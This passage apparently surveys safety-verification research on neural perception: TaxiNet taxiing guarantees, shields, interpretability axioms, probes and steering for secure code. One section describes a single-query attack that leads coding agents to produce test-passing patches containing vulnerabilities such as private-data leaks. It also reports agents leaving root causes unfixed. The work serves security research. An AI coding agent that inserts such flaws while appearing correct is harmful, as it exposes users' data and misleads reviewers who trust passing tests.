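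They also added a guard, a run-time check on each image. They lacked the training data and network type that standard robustness checks need, so they searched TaxiNet's neuron values for patterns associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern matched 755 of 5,554 images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all 755. The guard uses neuron values only as warning signs, whereas Geng and colleagues use them to define correct behaviour. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops after ten rejections in a row.

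The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images (17.9 per cent). On the rest, TaxiNet's accuracy rose to 76.0 per cent for heading and 65.8 per cent for position. The hand calculation above then gives a 0.4 per cent chance of breaking the heading limit within two steps, down from 1 per cent. The guard is crude, since TaxiNet had chosen the correct heading band for 840 of the rejected images.

### When errors come in runs

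The analysis assumes that each image is an independent draw from a fixed distribution for the aircraft's current state. In an invented example, an aircraft visits the edge of the taxiway ten times, with a 2 per cent chance of misreading the edge on each visit. If the visits are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If a guard catches half the misreads, pausing the aircraft safely each time before letting it continue, the chance of an uncaught error falls to 1 per cent per visit and about 10 per cent over ten visits.

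But suppose the misreadings come from glare that lasts all day and occurs on 2 per cent of days. The average error rate is still 2 per cent per visit. The chance of at least one error in a day's ten visits falls to 2 per cent, but on a day with glare all ten visits produce errors. The probability of errors on two given consecutive visits in the same day is 2 per cent, compared with 0.04 per cent if visits were independent. The aircraft can often recover from one misreading at the next step, but a run of them can take it off the taxiway.

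The guard has the same problem. If rejections were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be about 3 in 100 million. But if poor light caused the first rejection, the guard will probably reject a photograph taken a moment later too.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. The team, led by Watson at the University of Pennsylvania, split Boeing's images into bright and dark sets and found that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.3 per cent on the bright images and 53.9 per cent on the dark ones. They then made a separate probability table for each set and analysed journeys made up of 20-step stretches. The figures below are the highest chance of failure over two stretches when the aircraft has at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the centre line and pointing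 straight.

| Lighting | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Chosen afresh at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the 2023 method, which pools all the images. Its figure is ten times too high for a bright journey and far too low for a dark one.

Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for journeys with unpredictable lighting. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that holds again after every stretch, provided the aircraft has not failed. If the chance of failure in any stretch that starts under this condition is at most ε, then the chance over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright stretches alone, they prove this with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 10 per cent over ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, ε is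 0.306, which gives a bound of 52 per cent over just two. No regulator would accept that figure, but comparing the two bounds shows the designers that darkness is the problem.

They found a similar weak spot in a simulated race car that senses the track with a laser scanner. From a good start, its chance of failure was at most 6.9 per cent over four right turns and 33.8 per cent over four left turns.

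These guarantees still assume that readings within each lighting condition are independent. An expert also has to list the conditions in advance and supply images for each, so the guarantees don't cover a condition the expert left out, such as glare on a wet taxiway. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the error figures because their models are highly simplified.

### Assuming the worst of the network

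Another way to avoid the independence assumption is to assume nothing about the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, let TaxiNet give any answer at any time and ask which sequences of answers would keep the aircraft safe. The method has three main steps:

1. Check that the controller and the aircraft are safe when the network is always right.
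2. Let the network give arbitrary answers, and work backwards from each violation to the answers that make it unavoidable.
3. Forbid those answers and allow all others.

The result is the weakest condition on the network's outputs that guarantees safety, and it allows many errors. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the centre line and pointing right. TaxiNet may report this correctly, or it may place the aircraft on the centre line and pointing right, or on the right and pointing straight. The controller turns left in all three cases, so the two mistakes are harmless. Any other report could take the aircraft off the taxiway. Rules like this are specifications for the network derived from the system's requirements, and Boeing has used them to help work out what the network must do.

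The condition can also serve as a run-time monitor that stops the aircraft when TaxiNet produces a forbidden output. The monitor is small, with 7 states for three position bands and 301 states for 101 bands. The larger version takes 82 seconds to compute. PRISM confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either requirement.

The drawback is that the monitor often stops the aircraft. Based on the probabilities in the paper's appendix, the chance of a stop within the first two readings is about 8 per cent. The chance of a stop at some point approaches 100 per cent as the journey gets longer, although more slowly with a more accurate network.

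The guarantee requires no assumptions about images, but it depends on the model of the aircraft. The monitor receives only TaxiNet's outputs, yet it has exactly one state for each safe position and heading that the aircraft can reach. It can track the aircraft because, in the model, every command has exactly the intended effect. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind could move the aircraft without the monitor detecting it.

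### Choosing and blocking actions

The methods described so far evaluate an existing controller. Controller synthesis uses the network's measured error rates to design a controller that meets the safety requirement despite the errors. Calinescu, Imrie, Mangal and colleagues published such a method in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2024. Mangal describes its use in keeping drivers alert in cars that share control with them and in preventing collisions between mobile service robots.

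A shield leaves the controller in place and blocks any action it cannot show to be safe enough. If the system always has access to its true state, a model checker can work out the permitted actions for each state, but a system that relies on a camera has only an estimate of its state.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), led jointly by William Scarbro at Colorado State and Calum Imrie at the University of York, replaces the single estimate with a set of possible states. The method uses conformal prediction, which relies on labelled examples to decide how large the set must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

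The 95 per cent figure holds only if the situations met in use resemble the labelled examples, but a shield changes the aircraft's actions and therefore the situations it meets. Scarbro and colleagues state the safety guarantee they want for this shield but leave its proof to future work. Their theorem covers systems that perceive perfectly. Suppose each permitted action leaves a risk of at most λ, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. Then the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided that the system starts safely and always has a permitted action. With λ = 0.1, the bound reaches 96 per cent after 30 steps, so it is of little use for long journeys.

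They tested the shield on a simulated taxiway with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft, using 5,500 images and journeys of up to 30 steps. The robot was generally less likely to fail than with a shield that relies on the network's single answer. At the 95 per cent setting, it was also more likely to complete its journey. At 99 per cent and above, the sets were often so large that no action was acceptable in every state in the set, and the robot got stuck. Some of the drop in failures at those settings came from journeys that ended early.

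*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids the problem of changing situations by measuring error rates separately for each true state. A new controller may take the aircraft to the edge of the taxiway more often, but that does not change how often the network misreads the edge when the aircraft is there.

They give each rate as an interval so as not to ignore rare errors. If a particular misreading never occurs in 100 images, a 95 per cent interval still allows a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent. A system with 15 states and 15 possible answers has 225 such rates. For all 225 intervals to be right at once with 95 per cent confidence, each must be wider, and the upper limit in this example rises to 8.7 per cent.

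While the system runs, the shield keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. In Scarbro and Mangal's worked example, there are two states, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an answer that it gives 70 to 90 per cent of the time in state 1 and 20 to 40 per cent of the time in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

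> (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54.

Taking the opposite end of each range gives the highest probability, 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield uses the lower figure. It permits the action if the designer requires a 0.5 probability of safety and blocks it if the designer requires 0.6. With more states, exact bounds take too much computation, so the shield uses wider bounds, which can only make it block more actions.

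Unlike the 2025 shield, this one has a proven guarantee under imperfect perception. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, any action the shield permits is, with at least the required probability, one that a shield with perfect knowledge would also permit. From this, Scarbro and Mangal derive a safety bound for journeys of limited length. The proof assumes a finite number of states and an exact model of how the system moves. The error rates may vary from step to step, but only within their intervals. If glare raised a misreading rate from 2 to 100 per cent, the rate would fall outside its interval and the guarantee would no longer hold.

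Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four simulated problems, including the taxiing task, and report that it and its variants were safer than existing shields. The shield was most useful where one built on single error rates was too optimistic and one that didn't use the rates was too cautious. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version, which samples possible probabilities instead of bounding them, could handle larger models but lacks the guarantee.

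## What networks represent inside, and the security of AI-written code

The safety proofs for the taxiing aircraft treat its perception network as a black box. In the *Research Statement*, Mangal also argues for looking inside networks, and calls understanding what they learn internally "one of the grand challenges of our times". The work involves finding which human concepts a network represents and what algorithm it runs on them. Concepts could also make specifications easier to write, since an engineer can state a requirement about a centre line but not about millions of pixel values.

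### Rules about human concepts

Mangal observes that the early layers of a typical network extract concepts from the input, and the later layers use those concepts to make a decision. A rule can therefore tie neuron values to a concept. An invented example is "if neuron 7 is above 0.2 and neuron 12 is below 0.1, the image shows a centre line".

At the software engineering conference FASE in 2023, Mangal and five co-authors presented a way to find such rules. People label a small set of images by whether the concept is present. A standard learning method then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about neuron values that separates the two groups. Each path through the tree gives a rule. The concept can differ from the network's own answers. In *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), which builds on the method, one concept for a digit-reading network is "line", which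 covers the digits 1, 4 and 7.

Mangal and co-authors labelled 450 images for TaxiNet, the aircraft's perception network, and used half to find rules and half to test them. Rules about the centre line identified 1,822 of 2,000 images as showing it and 79 as lacking it. TaxiNet did badly when the centre line wasn't visible, so such a rule could serve as a run-time check. On a larger network that detects objects in street scenes, each rule used only 10 to 25 of a layer's nearly 800,000 neurons. Those rules had no exceptions in the images used to find them, but on new images they were right only 69 to 74 per cent of the time. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, a replication study from 2025, describes the early results as encouraging but calls for more evidence before industrial use.

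Labelling images by hand is slow. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP instead, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of 512 numbers, which gives a direction in space. The closer the directions of a picture and a text, the better the text fits the picture. This makes it possible to write rules such as

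> predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears,

which means that whenever the network answers "truck", its internal representation must fit "wheels" better than "ears".

The network they tested, an image classifier called ResNet18, represents each image internally as a list of 512 numbers, so they trained a linear map from that list to CLIP's. A solver then searches for a point that the network classifies as a truck but where "ears" scores higher than "wheels". If there is none, the rule holds. The search takes seconds at most because it involves only linear inequalities. Nobody can define the set of all realistic images, so the search covers a box that runs from the lowest to the highest value of each number on known truck images.

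Before attempting proofs, Mangal and colleagues checked whether CLIP's concepts match human ones. They drew up 522 comparisons like the one above, 72 of them for trucks. On test images of trucks, the comparisons held at consistently high rates, except for those involving the concept "text".

If CLIP represents a concept incorrectly, the proof holds only for CLIP's version of it. For example, if CLIP confused wheels with round headlights, the solver could prove the truck rule for a classifier that ignores wheels. The map between the two networks can also be misleading. In one case, the classifier labelled a plane as a ship. CLIP labelled the plane correctly when given the picture, but chose "ship" when given the classifier's representation through the map. Mangal and colleagues therefore call their verification sound only with respect to the chosen interpretation of the concepts, and advise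 against using it for concepts that CLIP represents poorly.

### Testing an explanation of an algorithm

A mechanistic interpretation is a human-readable account of a network's internal computation. Researchers had produced several, mostly for small networks, but had no agreed way to decide whether one was right. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposed a set of tests. Nils Palumbo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the work.

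The idea comes from abstract interpretation, which computes with simplified descriptions of a program's values. Here the explanation is a short program with the same number of steps as the network. The network works on activations, which are lists of numbers, and the program works on symbols that a person can read. An abstraction function, α, turns activations into symbols, and a concretisation function, γ, turns symbols back into activations.

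Palumbo and colleagues state four testable axioms, each of which must hold at every step for all but a small share ε of inputs:

1. Prefix equivalence: if the network and the program both run from the start to this step, the network's activations translate into the program's symbols.
2. Component equivalence: if the program performs only this step, starting from a translation of the network's own activations, the results still match.
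3. Prefix replaceability: if the program performs every step so far and the network finishes the job, the final answer does not change.
4. Component replaceability: if the program performs only this step and the network does the rest, the final answer does not change.

Write t₁…ᵢ for the first i steps of the network and h₁…ᵢ for those of the program. For a random input x, the first axiom is

> Pr( αᵢ(t₁…ᵢ(x)) = h₁…ᵢ(α₀(x)) ) ≥ 1 − ε.

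The left side of the equation runs the network and then translates. The right side translates the input and then runs the program.

To estimate ε, an analyst counts mismatches on a test set and calculates an upper confidence limit with Clopper–Pearson, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. With no mismatches in 80,000 inputs, the 95 per cent limit is still 0.0037 per cent. The test inputs need no labels, but they must come from the distribution the explanation is meant to cover.

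### The algorithm inside a small transformer

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with two parts, at least one of which must be true. For example,

> (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)

is satisfiable, because setting x₀ to true and the other two variables to false makes both clauses true. The network had to say whether formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables were satisfiable. It had two layers, known as blocks, and reached 99.76 per cent accuracy on new formulas.

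Fast algorithms for 2-SAT exist, but the network had learned something closer to brute force. The recovered program has three steps:

1. The first block reads the formula and stores each clause at the position of its second part.
2. Neurons in the second block test the formula against particular settings of the variables. Five variables allow only 32 settings, and 34 neurons do nearly all the work. One of them, for instance, fires when the formula is true with x₀ true and the other four variables false.
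3. The output layer answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons fires strongly enough.

Some neurons follow less tidy rules, such as firing if one setting works and another does not. Palumbo and colleagues described these neurons with small decision trees. The table gives the resulting upper limits on the error, as percentages of formulas.

| Axiom | Step 1: clauses | Step 2: settings | Step 3: answer |
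|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004 | 18.2 | 1.3 |
| Component equivalence | 0.004 | 18.2 | 0.4 |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Component replaceability | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The program predicts the network's answer very well but the state of its neurons less well. The 18.2 per cent error rate is strict, since a formula counts as an error if the program is wrong about any of the 34 neurons. Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler description, in which each neuron fires if any of a few settings works. It was wrong about the neurons on 30.9 per cent of formulas but about the final answer on only 0.3 per cent. Comparing only the final answers would therefore have favoured the simpler description, even though it fits the neurons less well.

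The translation functions also affect the results. In step 2, α counts a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5, but γ sets active neurons to 2. If both had used 0.5, replacing the first two steps would have changed the answer on about 25 per cent of formulas instead of 1.3 per cent. The actual network often relies on several moderately active neurons together, which the program's "any neuron fires" rule leaves out.

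### Why checking each part is not enough

Suppose an explanation has ten steps, and testing each step alone shows that it is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs. The errors might all fall on different inputs, so these tests guarantee only that the whole chain is right on at least 90 per cent of inputs. In general, if each of i steps has an error rate of at most ε, the whole chain has an error rate of at most i × ε. With a hundred steps at 1 per cent each, this bound reaches 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. Even if the errors were independent, a hundred steps would leave a 63 per cent chance of at least one error. The two replaceability axioms require extra assumptions for even this weak bound.

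Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by damaging their own explanation. In the program's first step, they gave each clause a 1 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one. Since a formula has ten clauses, this spoiled nearly 10 per cent of formulas. The results of the component tests for the second and third steps did not change, because those tests start from the network's correct activations. The prefix tests detected the damage, and the error in the final answer rose from 1.3 to 3.2 per cent.

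Errors can also shrink from one step to the next. In the undamaged explanation, the error falls from 18.2 per cent at the second step to 1.3 per cent at the third, because one wrong neuron rarely matters if another has already detected a working setting. Adding up the component errors would greatly overstate this explanation's error, so an analyst has to run the prefix tests in either case.

They also tested Nanda and colleagues' well-known 2023 explanation of a network that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. It passed all four axioms, with no mismatches on the test set. But its middle step produces continuous values, so the analyst has to decide when two values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues treated values as equal if they had the same effect on the later steps. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the explanation failed on every input.

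### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Other researchers had proposed formal tests based on interventions. Causal abstraction changes a value inside the network, makes the corresponding change in the simplified model, and checks whether both have the same effect on the output. Causal scrubbing replaces an activation with one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent, and checks whether the output stays the same. Palumbo and colleagues describe both methods as complementary to their axioms, but object that they tend to compare outputs without directly checking that the intermediate steps match.

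In a known example, two explanations give identical outputs, but one has a number x at an intermediate step where the other has 1/x. Causal scrubbing gives both a perfect score. The axioms can rule out the wrong explanation only if the analyst restricts the translation functions α and γ, for instance to linear ones. Otherwise, α and γ can convert x to 1/x, and the wrong explanation passes.

The older methods have the advantage of working directly on networks with parallel branches. The four axioms assume a single chain of steps, so Palumbo and colleagues had to extend them to cover branches. If two branches do the same job, replacing one with a faulty explanation may change nothing, because the other still supplies the right value. The researchers sketch a test that would find the fault by replacing both at once, but there is not yet an efficient way to run it.

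Scale is a harder problem for all of these methods. The axioms can be used to test an explanation but not to produce one, and the 2-SAT network needed detailed manual analysis even though it has only two blocks. Palumbo and colleagues also outlined a test of a published account of how a language model identifies which person in a sentence receives something. They did not run the full test because the account does not specify how the model combines information from several components that do the same job.

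### Whether code models recognise insecure code

In a large model, looking for one concept is more practical than recovering a whole algorithm. In models that write code, Mangal looks for the difference between secure code and vulnerable code, which has flaws an attacker could exploit. The IARPA grant for 2025 to 2027, "Adversarial Perturbations and Self-Defenses for LLMs on Coding Tasks", is on the same subject. Păsăreanu leads the project, and Mangal's CV lists Colorado State's share as $305,000.

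The perturbations in the grant's title are edits to code that don't change its behaviour, such as renaming a variable. Early results in the *Research Statement* suggest that such edits easily mislead language models asked to name a function from its body. Code has an advantage over images here because program analysis can rewrite equivalent programs into one standard form before the model processes them.

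Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, tested whether code models fail to spot vulnerabilities because they lack the knowledge or because prompts do not bring it out. When they asked models whether a piece of code had a particular flaw, giving a description and four examples, the answers were about as good as guessing. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, on about 50 to 150 examples for each of nine types of flaw. The probes did much better, and their accuracy increased with model size.

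A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Steering is a stronger test because it changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. The simplest of Yu and colleagues' four methods computes a correction by subtracting the average activation for vulnerable code from the average for secure code. If the averages were (0, 1) and (2, 1), the correction would be (2, 0). While the model writes, a probe for each type of flaw checks the activations before every token, or word fragment. If it detects a risk, the system adds the correction for that flaw. The corrections fade as the text grows, because the model wrote noticeably less working code when they didn't.

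The table shows results, in per cent, for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model. The last column gives the best of the four methods for each size.

| Model size (parameters) | Flaws judged correctly: prompt | Flaws judged correctly: probe | Secure code: unsteered | Secure code: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51 | 69 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| 7 billion | 49 | 79 | 76.8 | 85.7 |
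| 14 billion | 40 | 82 | 87.8 | 88.5 |

Only the middle model improved much. The largest model had the most accurate probes but gained less than a percentage point, so better detection did not lead to better steering. For the middle model, the abstract reports gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 points on a test of whether the code works, but these come from different methods. The method with the largest security gain raised the score on that test by 1.3 points.

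"Secure" here means that CodeQL, a program analysis tool, found none of the main flaws it checked for. Such tools often disagree. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), three of them, including CodeQL, raised 1,383 alerts about code changes by the AI agent OpenHands, and a majority vote among the tools reduced these to 195 vulnerabilities. Steering also covers only known types of flaw, because each type needs its own probe and examples.

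### Patches that pass the tests

Coding agents go further than code models. They read a bug report, edit the program and submit a patch, which developers usually judge by running tests. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* (2025), led by Peng and co-written by Song, Mangal and colleagues, showed that a patch can pass every test and still contain a vulnerability. For example, a patch might fix a crash in a login page but also write passwords to a public log, and it would still look correct if no test examined the log.

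Peng and colleagues designed an attack that leads agents to write such patches. It takes a single query and no access to the agent's internals. They tested it on real bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and all 12 combinations of agent and model they tried were vulnerable. With OpenHands and GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 40.7 per cent of the time for one type of flaw, which exposes private information. They add that well-meaning developers can cause the same problem by accident.

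Agents also write insecure code even when no one is attacking them. At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Songwen Zhao and colleagues presented a benchmark that scores both function and security. The agent that did best on function produced working code for 57 per cent of tasks, but only 11.8 per cent of its solutions were also secure. Adding hints about likely flaws raised security by about 3 points and lowered the share of working code by up to 7 points.

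Agents often fail even at fixing a known vulnerability. In *PatchBench* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 58.2 per cent of tasks on a budget of up to $25 per task. Few runs used the full budget, so a larger one would have helped little. In 47 of 87 failures, the agent added an incomplete check near the symptom and left the cause in place.

### Scoring code as it is written

If tests miss vulnerabilities, a coding system needs another way to detect them, preferably before the program is finished. In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this. It splits code into steps, roughly at blank lines, and scores each step given everything before it. The score is the model's probability that the step is secure minus its probability that the step is vulnerable, so it lies between −1 and 1.

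The training labels come mostly from vulnerable programs paired with their repaired versions. Steps in the vulnerable version that the repair changed are labeled "vulnerable", and the rest are labeled "secure". Yu and colleagues left out two popular data sets in which vulnerable programs were up to three times as long as secure ones, because a model could have learned to classify programs by length.

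The system scores a whole program by averaging the scores of its steps, with more weight on risky ones. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8. Their plain average is 0.33, which looks safe. When the formula's adjustable "temperature" is 1, each score r gets a weight of e⁻ʳ. The weighted average is then −0.35, because the bad step has more weight than the two good ones together.

The results vary widely between data sets. On PrimeVul, the model judged both versions correctly in 93.7 per cent of pairs, whereas GPT-4 did so in 12.9 per cent and random guessing in 22.7 per cent. On SVEN, a smaller, hand-labelled collection, its accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the best earlier method. Yu and colleagues also tested the model on a third collection, PreciseBugs, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. They report a perfect score for unfinished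 code but only 0.59 for complete programs. Unfinished code should be harder to judge, and the labels for that test came from the same automatic process as the training labels, so the perfect score may partly reflect how the labels were made.

The scores can also guide a code model as it writes. The model proposes several versions of the next step, and the system favours those with the best security scores. On a benchmark that requires code to be both working and secure, this raised the share of successful first choices by about 13 percentage points. On general programming problems, it matched or slightly improved on the usual way of choosing in most comparisons, so the extra security did not clearly make the code less likely to work.
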